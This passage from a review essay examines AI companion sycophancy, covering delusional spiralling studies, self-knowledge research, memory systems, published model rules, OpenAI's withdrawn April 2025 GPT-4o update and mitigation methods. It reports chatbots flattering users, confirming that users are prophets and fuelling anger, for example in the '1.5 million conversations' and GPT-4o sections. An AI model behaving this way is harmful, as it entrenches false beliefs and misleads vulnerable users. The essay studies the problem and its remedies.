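Here β is the initial strength of the influence and λ is how fast it fades. The half-life is the number of turns it takes the influence to fall by half. If several delusional messages come close together, their influences add up.

| Influence | Initial strength (β) | Half-life, in turns | Average influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
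| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

Users strongly affected the chatbot's next reply, but the effect faded almost at once. The chatbot's influence on itself was the largest on average, at 1.09, which roughly triples the odds of another delusional message. This makes sense because a chatbot generates each reply from the conversation so far, including its own earlier claims. Once it has told someone that they are a prophet, it tends to continue as if this were settled. Mehta and colleagues therefore suggest testing whether chatbots can recover after a harmful reply, as well as whether they avoid giving one.

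The model fits the logs much better when it includes the chatbot's influence on the user. But this doesn't prove that the chatbot changed anyone's mind, because delusional messages would also cluster together if the user and chatbot spent an hour on the same subject. The labels were also unreliable. When the AI labeller marked a user's message as delusional, most human raters disagreed with it about a third of the time.

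Researchers can't ethically try to make people delusional, so some have turned to simulations. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a user who reasons perfectly by Bayes' rule but assumes that the chatbot is impartial. For example, the user might wonder whether their new theory of physics is right, when it is wrong and 60% of the relevant facts count against it. At each turn, the user voices an opinion, and the chatbot looks at two facts and mentions one. An impartial chatbot picks at random, while a sycophantic one picks or invents a fact that supports what the user just said.

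In this simulation, each supporting fact multiplies the odds that the theory is right by 1.5, so a user who starts at 50% needs only twelve more supporting facts than opposing ones to become 99% sure. When the chatbot was always sycophantic, half of the simulated users became at least 99% sure of something false within 100 turns.

Requiring the chatbot to tell the truth reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Only 40% of the facts support the theory, but a chatbot that can choose between two facts has at least one supporting fact 64% of the time (1 − 0.6 × 0.6). A user who keeps defending the theory would therefore hear true support for it in 64% of replies. A companion that picks selectively from a user's stored conversations can likewise present supporting facts more often than they occur in the full record.

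Warning users also helped only partly. Simulated users who knew the chatbot might be sycophantic soon noticed if it flattered them nearly all the time, and stopped trusting it. They were more vulnerable to a chatbot that flattered them in half of its replies or fewer. Its bias was even harder to detect if it also stuck to facts.

Chandra and colleagues modelled a belief about the outside world, and their simulated user had no other source of information. Real people can also draw on their memories and on colleagues, who may challenge a new theory of physics. The simulation shows that careful reasoning doesn't guarantee safety, but it doesn't measure how often real users come to harm.

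An experiment with 557 people supports part of the argument. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked participants to work out the rule behind number sequences such as 2-4-6. The rule was that all the numbers were even, but someone might guess "goes up by two". When a chatbot gave random examples that obeyed the rule, 29.5% of participants found it. With ordinary GPT-5.1, only 5.9% did, and participants still became more confident.

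A third version, instructed to praise people's thinking enthusiastically, did no worse than the ordinary one, and 11.8% of the people using it found the rule. This fits Rathje and colleagues' finding that one-sided facts strengthen people's opinions more than validation does.

### What 1.5 million conversations add

*Who's in Charge?* gives a better idea of frequency because it used a random sample of conversations from one week in December 2025. It looked for conversations that could distort a user's view of reality. About one in 1,300 of the sampled conversations (0.076%) fell into the severe category, which covers confirming delusional beliefs or providing fabricated information. In some of these, users believed they were prophets or divine beings, and Claude told them this was "CONFIRMED".

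The figure covers false beliefs about anything, not only delusional self-views, and the most common subject in moderate and severe cases was what other people were thinking. It also counts conversations rather than people, so one person who talks to Claude all day about being a prophet could add dozens of cases. But the researchers saw each conversation in isolation and could have missed beliefs that grew over several weeks.

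Agreeing with users was a more common source of distortion than inventing facts. Users typically asked for validation, received it, and then made larger claims based on it. The researchers also found signs that some users had acted on false beliefs, for example by ending relationships. Most of these users still expressed those beliefs rather than regret, so developers can't rely on users to complain when an app has misled them.

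A blunt "You are not a prophet" may not work either. Mehta and colleagues note that directly contradicting delusions is often ineffective, and Markant's model predicts that an unfamiliar app that did this would mostly lose the user's trust. A companion could instead acknowledge that the experience is frightening or exciting, say plainly that it doesn't share the belief, and encourage the user to talk to a doctor or someone they trust.

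### Adolescents with low self-esteem

Ashokkumar and Swann, citing *Feedback Seeking in Children and Adolescents* by Cassidy, Ziv and colleagues (2003), write that people start to prefer feedback that fits their self-views by middle childhood. So a teenager who feels stupid may already want a companion to agree. Teenagers may also be less sure of themselves than adults, and in Markant's model a less certain self-view is easier to change. If so, a companion could do them more good or more harm than it does adults.

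Chandra and colleagues compare sycophancy to co-rumination among adolescents, in which two friends keep validating each other's negative thoughts and become more anxious and depressed. This can look like a very good friendship from the outside, since both friends listen and neither passes judgement. An AI companion that acknowledges every painful feeling could have a similar effect, and unlike a friend, it is always available.

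Acknowledging distress is therefore probably best used to open the conversation. After telling a teenager that it makes sense to feel humiliated about a bad mark, a companion could ask which question went wrong. If Brummelman and colleagues' results carry over to older children, the companion should also avoid calling the teenager's next piece of work incredible.

### When other people deny someone's identity

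Some people face constant disbelief about who they are. A bisexual woman's parents may tell her that she is going through a phase, and strangers may keep asking an Asian American where they are "really" from. Confirmation may protect these people because it gives them something most of us get from those around us without noticing.

The evidence is suggestive. Some of the LGBTQ+ interviewees described earlier valued an agreeable AI for roughly this reason. Stephen Russell and colleagues (2018) found that transgender young people who could use their chosen name in more settings, such as home and school, had fewer symptoms of depression. Families that use a child's chosen name are probably supportive in other ways too, so the name may not explain all the difference.

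Confirming an identity is also easier to defend as accurate. When someone says they are bisexual, they know much more about it than their parents do, and the app needs no outside evidence to take them at their word. "I'm a prophet" and "I'm the only competent person at work," however, are claims about the world that other people can check. A user may make both kinds of claim in one message, and the app can accept that she is bisexual and still question her prediction that her sister will never speak to her again.

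Confirmation doesn't have to involve praise. Ashokkumar and Swann cite a 2018 study by Vázquez, Gómez and Swann in which people disparaged whoever gave them overly positive feedback about their group identities. A man who mentions that he is trans while asking for help with his CV may want the app to get his pronouns right and fix the CV without calling him brave.

Depending on one product for this recognition is risky. Pang and colleagues recount that when Replika suddenly removed erotic roleplay in February 2023, users described grief like that of losing a human partner, and moderators of a Replika forum pinned suicide hotlines. An isolated user would be less vulnerable to such a change if the companion helped them find other people who accept them.

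### Conditions, likely effects and evidence

| User and situation | Response | Likely effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low self-esteem | Sweeping or inflated praise | Discomfort, disbelief or avoiding challenges | Moderate: experiments with people, but not with chatbots |
| Low self-esteem, upset | Acknowledging the feeling, then specific and true praise | Easier to accept than cheerful reframing | Moderate, mostly for short-term effects |
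| Defensive about a flaw | Affirming a value or showing understanding before a challenge | More openness to the challenge | Moderate for people, weak for chatbots |
| Depressed, asking for criticism | Agreeing with the harsh self-view | Entrenchment | Good that depressed people seek criticism, weak that chatbots entrench it |
| Depressed, asking for reassurance | Repeating it on demand | Brief relief, then more asking | Weak: inferred from human relationships |
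| Grandiose or delusional | Agreeing, or supplying only supporting facts | A firmer and more elaborate belief | Moderate that it can happen, weak on how often and on cause |
| Adolescent with low self-esteem | Inflated praise, or endless sympathy | Avoiding challenges, or more anxiety and low mood | Weak for chatbots: inferred from research on children and friendships |
| Identity denied by others | Confirming the identity | Less isolation and distress | Weak to moderate: interviews and correlations |

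## How well an AI can know the person it describes

An AI companion has to know what users have done well to praise them, and where they are mistaken to challenge them, but it usually has only their own account. Praising someone for getting up before dawn to drive a person to hospital makes sense only if it happened. Telling a user "You've cancelled three times" is fair only if they haven't left out the times the other person cancelled. Even confirming a self-view takes more than agreeing with the last message, because someone who feels like a terrible friend on Tuesday night may not think so on Wednesday.

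### What people know about themselves

The psychologist Simine Vazire argued in *Who Knows What About a Person?* (2010) that whether we or our friends know us better depends on the trait. People should be the best judges of their own inner states, such as anxiety, because nobody else can feel them. Others should be better judges of evaluative traits (those people badly want to have or not to have), such as intelligence, because we have too much at stake to judge these calmly in ourselves.

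To test this, Vazire compared how 165 people rated themselves with how four friends and up to four strangers rated them. Washington University in St. Louis' *Others may know us better than we know ourselves, study finds* (2010) describes the tasks used to check these ratings. Participants took an IQ test, joined a leaderless group discussion, and gave a two-minute speech in front of a stern experimenter on what they liked and disliked about their bodies. Coders later watched films of the participants for signs of anxiety, such as nervous hand movements.

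Vazire summarised the results in an essay for the National Humanities Center, *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010):

| Kind of trait | Examples | More accurate judge |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | Anxiety, self-esteem | The person |
| Easy to see from outside | Assertiveness, talkativeness | No difference between the person and their friends |
| Evaluative | Intelligence, creativity | Friends |

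Friends tended to rate people more highly than people rated themselves, but they gave their highest ratings to the people who did best. Vazire wrote for the Association for Psychological Science that people's own ratings of their evaluative traits had almost no relationship to reality, because some people overestimated themselves and others underestimated themselves. On this evidence, people aren't good at judging claims like "I'm a terrible friend" or "I'm the only competent person at work."

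Later tests support parts of the model. In *The self–other knowledge asymmetry in cognitive intelligence, emotional intelligence, and creativity*, Neubauer, Pribil and colleagues (2018) gave ability tests to 233 14-year-olds and 215 18-year-olds. Among the 14-year-olds, only classmates and friends could judge verbal intelligence with any accuracy. Both the teenagers and their peers could judge creativity. *Believing in one's abilities*, a review of this and similar studies, reports that people mostly knew more about their own ability to deal with people than others did. That is a reason to give the self-critical friend's view of himself or herself a little more weight, although the person waiting at the restaurant also knows something about how the friend treats people.

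Outsiders can judge a person well partly because they can compare how different people respond to the same situation. *Accurate Self-Knowledge*, a chapter from a W. W. Norton psychology textbook, gives the example of a rude clerk at an airline counter. You learn very little about yourself by taking your boarding pass and leaving, but if you watch one passenger shrug and the next one shout, you learn something about both of them. The office worker who thinks everyone else is incompetent has probably never watched a colleague deal with the same difficult client.

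### Where a chatbot stands

A chatbot has no direct access to the user's feelings and can't observe their behavior the way a friend can. It may hear more about the user's fears than their friends do, but it knows how the user acts at dinner or at work only from what the user tells it. It therefore relies on the user's self-knowledge even for the traits that people judge least accurately in themselves.

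An AI companion does have direct evidence of how the user writes. It might learn something from this about their verbal ability, which other people often judge better than we do. It might also notice that a user has described six arguments without mentioning what the other person wanted. But people may be more careless or more polite with a chatbot than with people they know.

A chatbot can also draw on what people have written about other friendships and jobs, so it can tell the self-critical friend that most people cancel on someone occasionally. But it has never met the office worker's colleagues, so it can't tell the office worker how they would have handled the project.

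The users who most need an accurate opinion may be the hardest to understand. Talaifar et al. (2020) found that people with low self-esteem are among the most misunderstood, and the researchers' attempts to help others understand them largely failed. Replying to comments on the essay at the National Humanities Center, Vazire suggested that people very close to us are probably the best judges of traits that are both internal and evaluative, such as insecurity. An AI companion can't replace those people just by being available at all hours.

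### Judging personality from conversations

Most research on how well AI judges people compares its ratings with people's answers to questionnaires about themselves. These questionnaires usually cover the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards negative emotions).

In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (2025), Zhu, Jin and Coifman had three models rate the personalities of 518 people from transcripts of interviews about recent emotional and social experiences. No correlation between the models' ratings and people's self-ratings was higher than 0.27. At a correlation of 0.27, about 59 of every 100 people whom a model rated above average on a trait would also rate themselves above average.

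The models also rated people generously. For agreeableness and conscientiousness, they put nearly 300 more people in the high category than the roughly 100 whose own answers put them there. The friends in Vazire's study were generous too, but they could still tell which people were more intelligent.

Zhu and colleagues repeated the test with one model and got nearly the same ratings each time. But an app could make the same mistake every time it describes you, so consistency alone doesn't mean it knows you well.

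Other studies found closer agreement. Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, had 33 people complete 20 short chats designed to bring out their personalities, with questions such as how they had handled a recent mistake. Correlations between the ratings from the chats and people's questionnaire answers ranged from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.58 for extraversion. However, everyone did the chats before the questionnaire. Since people's self-ratings may move towards a chatbot's personality after a conversation, the chats could have affected their questionnaire answers.

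*Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* (Ringwald, Taxali et al., 2026) analyzed one-minute daily recordings in which 108 people described the day's most significant event, usually for two weeks. Six models rated the transcripts for signs of mental health problems, and their averaged scores had an average correlation of 0.42 with self-ratings. The correlation was highest, at 0.61, for negative emotions, which people are well placed to report. The models were worse at tracking how one person changed from day to day, with an average correlation of 0.28. A companion might therefore learn that someone is generally anxious and still misjudge how they feel on a given day.

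Real chat histories are messier than diaries because people also ask about recipes and spreadsheets. In *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) collected 62,090 chats from 668 ChatGPT users and trained models to sort people into three levels of each trait. The models did better than chance in several cases. They were 44% more accurate than the baseline for extraversion when using chats about relationships and personal reflection. If the baseline was a one-in-three guess, they were right about 48% of the time. In *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, Desmarais (2026) reports accuracy of up to 60% for traits such as agreeableness, which still means misjudging two users in five. The researchers used a much smaller type of model than today's companions use, so a newer model may do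 better.

### Agreement with a mistaken self-view

All these correlations measure whether an AI agrees with people about themselves. They can't show whether it would notice that someone was wrong. Suppose 100 office workers rate their own competence, and 70 are right. Compare an AI that repeats whatever they think with one that always judges them correctly:

| | Agrees with the worker | Is right about the worker |
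|---|---|---|
| AI that repeats the self-view | 100 | 70 |
| AI that judges everyone correctly | 70 | 100 |

A researcher who judged accuracy by self-ratings would choose the first AI, even though it was the one that told 30 people something false about themselves.

Asking users whether a description is accurate doesn't solve this problem. Participants in Matšenas and colleagues' study rated the AI's profiles about 4 out of 5 for accuracy, the same as the questionnaire's profiles. But a person with a mistaken self-view would presumably approve of a profile that shared the mistake. Matšenas and colleagues acknowledge that checking an AI against self-ratings is "inherently circular".

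Comparing the AI's ratings with those of people who know the user would help. *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, 2026) found that AI ratings agreed with self-ratings at least as well as other people's ratings typically do. But according to the University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*, the study didn't test the AI against the judgement of friends or family.

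An AI and a friend can agree with your view of yourself to the same extent and still disagree with each other. If the AI's and the friend's ratings of you each correlate at 0.42 with your own, the correlation between their ratings could be anywhere from −0.65 to 1. For example, the friend might know that you are kinder than you think, while the AI has only noticed that you apologise a lot.

Some of the evidence goes beyond questionnaires. Wright and colleagues found that AI ratings predicted people's daily behaviour and mental health, and Ringwald and colleagues found that theirs were related to the results of clinical interviews. This suggests the models pick up something real, but interviewers also rely heavily on what people tell them. A better test for companions, closer to Vazire's, would study people whose self-views are contradicted by their friends or their performance, and check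 whether the AI's descriptions match the self-views or the other evidence.

### What memory adds

A companion that remembers past conversations could draw on more than one bad evening. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) notes that people rarely tell a chatbot who they are, but often give hints while asking for help with emails or translations. Over several months, a user who calls themselves disorganised might mention planning two weddings and a house move. The textbook chapter describes how people with alcohol problems tend to blame a recent relapse on a stressful day, but later see it as part of a pattern. A record of earlier conversations might help someone notice such a pattern sooner.

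More text doesn't always improve a model's judgement. When Zhu and colleagues lengthened the excerpts from 100 to 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the correlations with self-ratings rose from mostly below 0.06 to as high as 0.22. Giving the model the full interview didn't raise them further.

An AI's memory can also record a user's opinion as a fact. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) includes instructions for a model that lists a user's stable characteristics and gives each a confidence score from 0 to 1. Anything the user has stated explicitly scores at least 0.9. "The user is a terrible friend" could go on the list with very high confidence because the score reflects how clearly the user said it. The instructions for another memory system, *PGMem* (2026), exclude momentary feelings and keep only what would be true of the user "in general". This rule is sensible,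 but it can still let through harsh self-judgments, because people who dislike themselves usually believe those judgments are true of them in general.

Repetition makes the problem worse if the system treats each mention as new evidence. When a user complains about incompetent colleagues in forty conversations, the system still has only that user's account. The system used in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) looks for recurring themes in up to 100 of a person's recent conversations. That is a reasonable way to find out what someone often talks about, but it can't establish that they are right.

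Users can't easily tell how much a companion knows about them either. In the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people felt increasingly understood by both the sycophantic and the neutral chatbot, even though the researchers erased the chat history after every conversation. The feeling grew faster with the sycophantic one.

### What models assume about users

A companion also has to work out what the user wants from a conversation. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) asked models to describe the person behind a message. For messages about personal dilemmas, the most common two-word phrase in the descriptions was "seeking validation". GPT-4o and Gemini used it in more than a quarter of their descriptions of people who had asked whether they were in the wrong.

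The researchers then had models score each message from 0 to 1 for assumptions such as "the user is right" and "the user has more information about the situation than the LLM". When someone wrote that their boyfriend had deleted all their photos, GPT-4o scored the second assumption 0.7 because the user had firsthand knowledge. That's fair, but someone can know far more than the AI about a relationship and still be wrong about it.

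To find out whether these assumptions affect replies, the researchers looked inside two Llama models. A language model represents a message as long lists of numbers, and Cheng and colleagues found a direction in those numbers that went with each assumption. They then changed the numbers while the model was writing:

new state = h + α × v

where h is the model's original state, v is the direction for an assumption, and α sets how far to push. A positive α strengthens the assumption and a negative one weakens it. Strengthening the assumption that users wanted emotional support made replies more validating, while strengthening the assumption that they wanted information made them less so. This is good evidence that the directions affect sycophancy, though Cheng and colleagues caution that they may capture related features of the wording instead of the assumptions themselves.

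Strengthening the assumption that users wanted objectivity unexpectedly made the replies more indirect, with more hedging and vague suggestions. A developer who simply tells a companion to be objective might get one that avoids answering.

Cheng and colleagues think models make these assumptions because they learn from conversations between people, who expect more comfort from each other than from an AI. For a set of posts asking "Am I in the wrong?", participants chose emotional support or reassurance 68% of the time when they thought about a person asking other people, and 54% when they imagined asking an AI. However, the first group said what the person was looking for, while the second said what they would expect to get, so the lower figure may not mean that people want less comfort from an AI.

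These experiments didn't test memory, but they suggest how it could increase sycophancy. If an app saves "The user needs encouragement" after one miserable evening, it may still assume this when the user wants a frank opinion of their business plan. Saved self-views could similarly lead the app to start by assuming the user is right.

There is some indirect evidence that reading more of someone's words doesn't necessarily make a model more detached. Cheng and colleagues had three models assess eight transcripts from six people who had suffered serious harm during delusional conversations with chatbots. With GPT-4o and Gemini, the assumptions linked to sycophancy grew stronger as the conversations went on. With Llama they weakened, possibly because that model handles long texts badly.

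### One side of a quarrel

Suppose a user writes: "My brother Tom screamed at me at Mum's sixtieth because I was half an hour late. It was humiliating. He's always been jealous of me. I'm not inviting him to my wedding. I'm right, aren't I?" The app has a saved note that the user had offered to bring the cake.

| What the AI can do | Examples |
|---|---|
| Assert | "Being shouted at in front of your family sounds humiliating." "You told me last month that you'd offered to bring the cake." |
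| Only ask | "Was everyone waiting for the cake?" "What did Tom say when he shouted?" "How do you think he'd describe it?" |
| Say it can't know | "I can't tell whether Tom is jealous of you, or which of you was more to blame." |

The AI can believe that the user felt humiliated, because people are good judges of their own feelings. It can probably also believe that the user was late, since people seldom invent facts that make them look worse. It has less reason to believe that Tom was jealous, because the user is guessing at his motive while angry with him.

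The user's account is some evidence that Tom was mostly to blame, but people tend to blame the other person even when they themselves are at fault. Suppose 90% of people would blame Tom if he were mostly at fault, and 60% would blame him even if they were mostly at fault themselves. If the AI starts by thinking the two cases are equally likely, the account should raise the probability it gives to Tom being mostly at fault from 50% to only 60% (0.9 ÷ 1.5). Hearing the same account again next week shouldn't raise it further.

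Tom might say that their mother's guests sat around for half an hour with no cake, and that he raised his voice only after the user laughed about it. Nothing in the user's message rules this out, and the user may not have lied, since "screamed" may be how it felt.

The AI can still give an opinion. It could say, "If he screamed at you just for being late, that was unfair. But I've only heard your side, and I don't know what the half hour was like for him. Was everyone waiting for the cake? You don't have to decide about the wedding tonight." Users may also lose less trust in the app when it asks a question than when it flatly contradicts them.

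The same caution applies when users blame themselves. If the message had been "I ruined Mum's birthday and Tom was right to scream at me", the AI would still have heard only one side, from someone who may be leaving out whatever counts in their favour. It could ask what their mother said about the evening before agreeing that the birthday was ruined.

If the user had written that Tom hit them and was on his way to their flat, the AI still couldn't know exactly what had happened. But it should help them get somewhere safe without waiting to hear Tom's side, because wrongly doubting them would do far more harm than wrongly believing them.

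## Honesty rules for personalised assistants

A companion that can't tell whether Tom was jealous still has to respond when a user asks. Developers try to settle in advance what it may say by publishing rules for their models. Most of these rules essentially allow a model to change its tone to suit the user, but not the substance of its answer. A gentle app and a blunt one should both tell the self-critical friend that three cancellations may have hurt someone and mention the drive to hospital.

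### What the companies have written

OpenAI publishes its rules as the Model Spec, which it revises every few months. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that, in the version of 29 October 2026, OpenAI tells its models not to say what they think people want to hear. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes a model being truthful about its uncertainty. That should cover admitting that it has heard only one side of a quarrel.

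How firmly a rule binds the model depends on its level of authority. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the version of October 2025, has five levels:

| Level | Who can override a rule at this level |
|---|---|
| Root | Nobody |
| System | OpenAI |
| Developer | OpenAI, or the company that builds an app on the model |
| User | Any of these, or the user, by saying so explicitly |
| Guideline | Any of these, even by a hint |

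The blogger Mowshowitz reports in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that "Don't be sycophantic" and "Do not lie" were both user-level rules in the February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec. A user's long history of giving praise a thumbs-up is only a hint, so it shouldn't switch off either rule. Style is easier to change. In OpenAI's example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly allowed swearing.

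OpenAI also promised that personalisation in ChatGPT would never override anything above the guideline level. It encourages companies that build apps on its models to follow the same principle, but doesn't require it. The levels of authority alone therefore wouldn't stop a companion company from instructing the model to call every user a wonderful friend, though OpenAI's usage policies might. Users typically can't see a developer's instructions, so they wouldn't know that the company had asked for the praise.

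The 2026 revision largely kept this hierarchy but removed most of the detailed rules about style. Cornelißen (2026) writes in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that style should now follow users' preferences more closely. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the deleted material included kindness and loving humanity, which aren't matters of style.

This objection shows a weakness in the distinction between tone and substance. Sometimes kindness affects only the wording, as in "I'm sorry, that sounds awful", but it can also affect what the app brings up, such as whether it mentions a fourth cancelled dinner to someone who is already crying.

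OpenAI also added a passage on the difference between what users want now and what they would want after thinking about it. Mowshowitz quotes its example of someone who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can point out what the user may have overlooked, but it must not treat its prediction of what they will decide as a decision they have already made. It should also use the user's history without generalising too far from it.

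Anthropic relies more on character and judgement than on ranked rules. *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) asks Claude to be tactful without being dishonest. It rules out flattery, white lies, and true statements chosen to leave a false impression. It also asks Claude not to encourage people to rely on it when this isn't in their genuine interest.

OpenAI treats honesty as a strong default that someone can explicitly change, while Anthropic allows almost no exceptions for anything Claude sincerely asserts. The difference matters most to companion companies, which have a commercial reason to ask for exceptions.

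Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models in September 2026. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. That ranking doesn't determine how a model should talk to someone who feels like a failure.

Replika has long advertised its companion as "always on your side". This slogan is not a policy, but it shapes what customers expect. It is also ambiguous, since being on the office worker's side could mean agreeing that the colleagues are fools or stopping the worker from saying so in a meeting.

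Written rules are only aims, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow them. Anthropic has published figures on how often Claude falls short by being sycophantic, for example by dropping a position under pressure or giving an idea more praise than it deserves. Willison (2026) quotes its finding that 9% of conversations about personal guidance were sycophantic overall, compared with 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The model can rarely check what users tell it about these subjects.

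### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI already had a rule against sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update that it soon had to withdraw. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. OpenAI later said that stored memories can worsen sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence that they do so in general.

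OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, calls the replies users received "overly supportive but disingenuous". According to the later account, which is more worrying, the model also fuelled people's anger and urged them to act on impulse. It might, for example, have made someone who was furious with their brother even angrier.

OpenAI had tested the update in three main ways that could have revealed the problem. The model generally did well on fixed sets of test questions, and the small number of users who tried it liked it. Experienced staff also talked to the model, and some of them felt that something was slightly off.

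None of the tests OpenAI required before release measured sycophancy, and nobody had listed it as something for staff to look for. Some staff were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI weighed their unease against good test results and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The problem staff had noticed in the tone was at least partly one of substance.

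The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation starts. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release, even when users in a trial like the model. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions early. Letting concerns block a release seems the most useful of these changes, because users' approval had helped mislead the company.

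Two other promises from OpenAI are less reassuring. It said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which is better than counting quick reactions, but people can also become satisfied with flattery after months of it. It also said users would be able to choose from several default personalities, which lets them avoid a tone they dislike but doesn't make any of the personalities honest.

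According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI was still trying to reduce "overly flattering language" in ChatGPT on 29 October 2026, the day the new Model Spec came out. It updated GPT-6 that day for people on the free plan and the cheaper Go plan, also aiming to make it more concise, but left the main GPT-6 model for Plus and Pro subscribers unchanged.

### Whether warmth makes a model less accurate

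If tone and substance were fully separate, a developer could train a model to be warmer without making it wrong more often. Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Hafner and Luc Rocher tested this in a paper published in *Nature* in 2026. They further trained five language models on replies they had rewritten to sound warmer while keeping the same content. They then asked the original and warm versions questions with known answers, including some about medicine and conspiracy theories.

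The warm versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals on the tasks. They were also more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, especially when users said they were sad. Yet they did about as well as the originals on standard tests of ability, so a developer who checked only those tests could have missed the problem.

Any extra training might damage a model, so the researchers also trained some models to sound cold. The cold models didn't lose accuracy in the same way, which suggests that warmth was responsible for the loss. A plausible explanation is that people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting each other. A model that learns to write like them may pick up both habits, even if its developers meant to teach only warmth.

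This result suggests that developers need to check what else changes when they adjust a companion's tone. It doesn't prove that warm models have to be inaccurate, because the researchers tested only one way of adding warmth. A developer could also reward the model for being right while training it to be kind. The test questions also had correct answers, so applying the result to a statement like "I'm a terrible friend" takes some guesswork.

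In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, a warm tone alone didn't make people feel more in the right, so the difficulty seems to be training a model to be reliably both warm and honest. A company that makes its companion friendlier should retest whether it still corrects people, particularly when they are upset.

### Ways to make a model less sycophantic

The simplest method is to tell the model not to be sycophantic, but the wording of the user's message may matter more. In *Ask Don't Tell* (2026), Magda Dubois and colleagues gave models the same content in different wordings. Models were much more sycophantic when the content was phrased as a statement than as a question. They also became more sycophantic as users sounded more certain, and when users wrote in the first person.

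People usually express self-views as confident, first-person statements, such as "I'm the only competent person at work", and all three features make a sycophantic answer more likely. Dubois and colleagues found that having the model turn such a statement into a question before answering made it less sycophantic, and that this worked better than telling it not to be sycophantic. Here the question might be "Is this person the only competent one at their work?", which makes it more natural to mention the colleague who rescued the project.

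The method needs little extra computation and no new training. But people don't always want an answer when they make a statement. If someone writes "I'm a terrible friend" at midnight, and the app silently turns this into a question about whether it is true, it may reply with a balanced assessment when the person mainly needed sympathy. The app could use the question to decide what to claim, and still begin by responding to how the user feels.

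Developers can also change the training. Shapira and colleagues, who worked out when training on people's preferences increases sycophancy, proposed subtracting a penalty from the scores of replies that agree with a user's mistake. In the earlier example, a model agreed with mistakes 40% of the time, and agreeing replies scored half a point higher. Taking half a point off those replies closes the gap, so by the simplified formula

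change ≈ 1 × 0.4 × 0.6 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0

The model would still agree with mistakes 40% of the time, because this penalty only stops training from increasing that rate. A larger penalty would reduce it.

There is no answer key for how people see themselves, so it is hard to know which replies to penalise. Penalising all agreement would teach the model to argue with people who are right about themselves. Developers could start with made-up cases that include the relevant facts, such as an office worker whose saved conversations mention a failed project.

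### What the law adds

Very few laws deal with flattery directly. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI that materially distorts people's behaviour through purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban might cover an app that flattered a user into handing over their savings, but probably not one that told a would-be teacher "You're a natural", even if the user quit their job because of it. It would be hard to show that the company had used a manipulative technique.

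California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, partly addresses excessive use. If a company knows that a user is a minor, its chatbot must remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that they aren't talking to a human. This requirement doesn't cover what the chatbot says between reminders.

A Washington State law enacted in 2026 treats excessive praise designed to foster emotional attachment in minors as a manipulative technique. From January 2027, companies must take steps to prevent it. They will have to work out when praise becomes excessive and how to tell what it was designed to do. The rule does not cover adults.

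### Four requests

*Comfort after a failure.* Suppose a user has failed a driving test for the third time and writes, "Please just make me feel better." The companies' rules mostly agree on this case. The app can say that failing again after so much practice is miserable, and that plenty of good drivers needed several attempts. It shouldn't say the examiner was unfair unless it has some reason to think so.

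Anthropic discusses a harder case in Claude's constitution, in which someone's pet has died of an illness that could have been treated if caught sooner. If the owner asks whether they could have done anything differently, Claude shouldn't claim that nothing could have been done. It can say that things look clearer in hindsight and that the owner's grief shows how much they cared.

Anthropic draws a similar line, because choosing which truths to mention can also mislead people. A reply should be judged by whether it would leave the user with a false belief. Hearing about other people's attempts won't make the driver think they passed. But if they have told the app that they still can't judge a roundabout, and they ask whether they are ready to book a fourth test next week, comfort alone wouldn't answer the question.

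*A verdict on one's talent.* Another user pastes in the first chapter of a novel and asks, "Do I have real talent?" In its 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI wanted its model to be a "firm sounding board" for people's work rather than "a sponge that doles out praise". Anthropic wants praise to match merit. Under either rule, an app that found the dialogue lively and the plot hard to follow should say both, in whatever tone the user prefers.

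The rules are less helpful with the word "talent". The app can say that a chapter shows how well someone wrote that chapter, but not how good they could become. It might add that the dialogue is the strongest part and ask what the user is deciding. Someone who writes for fun at weekends needs a different amount of detail from someone about to resign and live on their savings.

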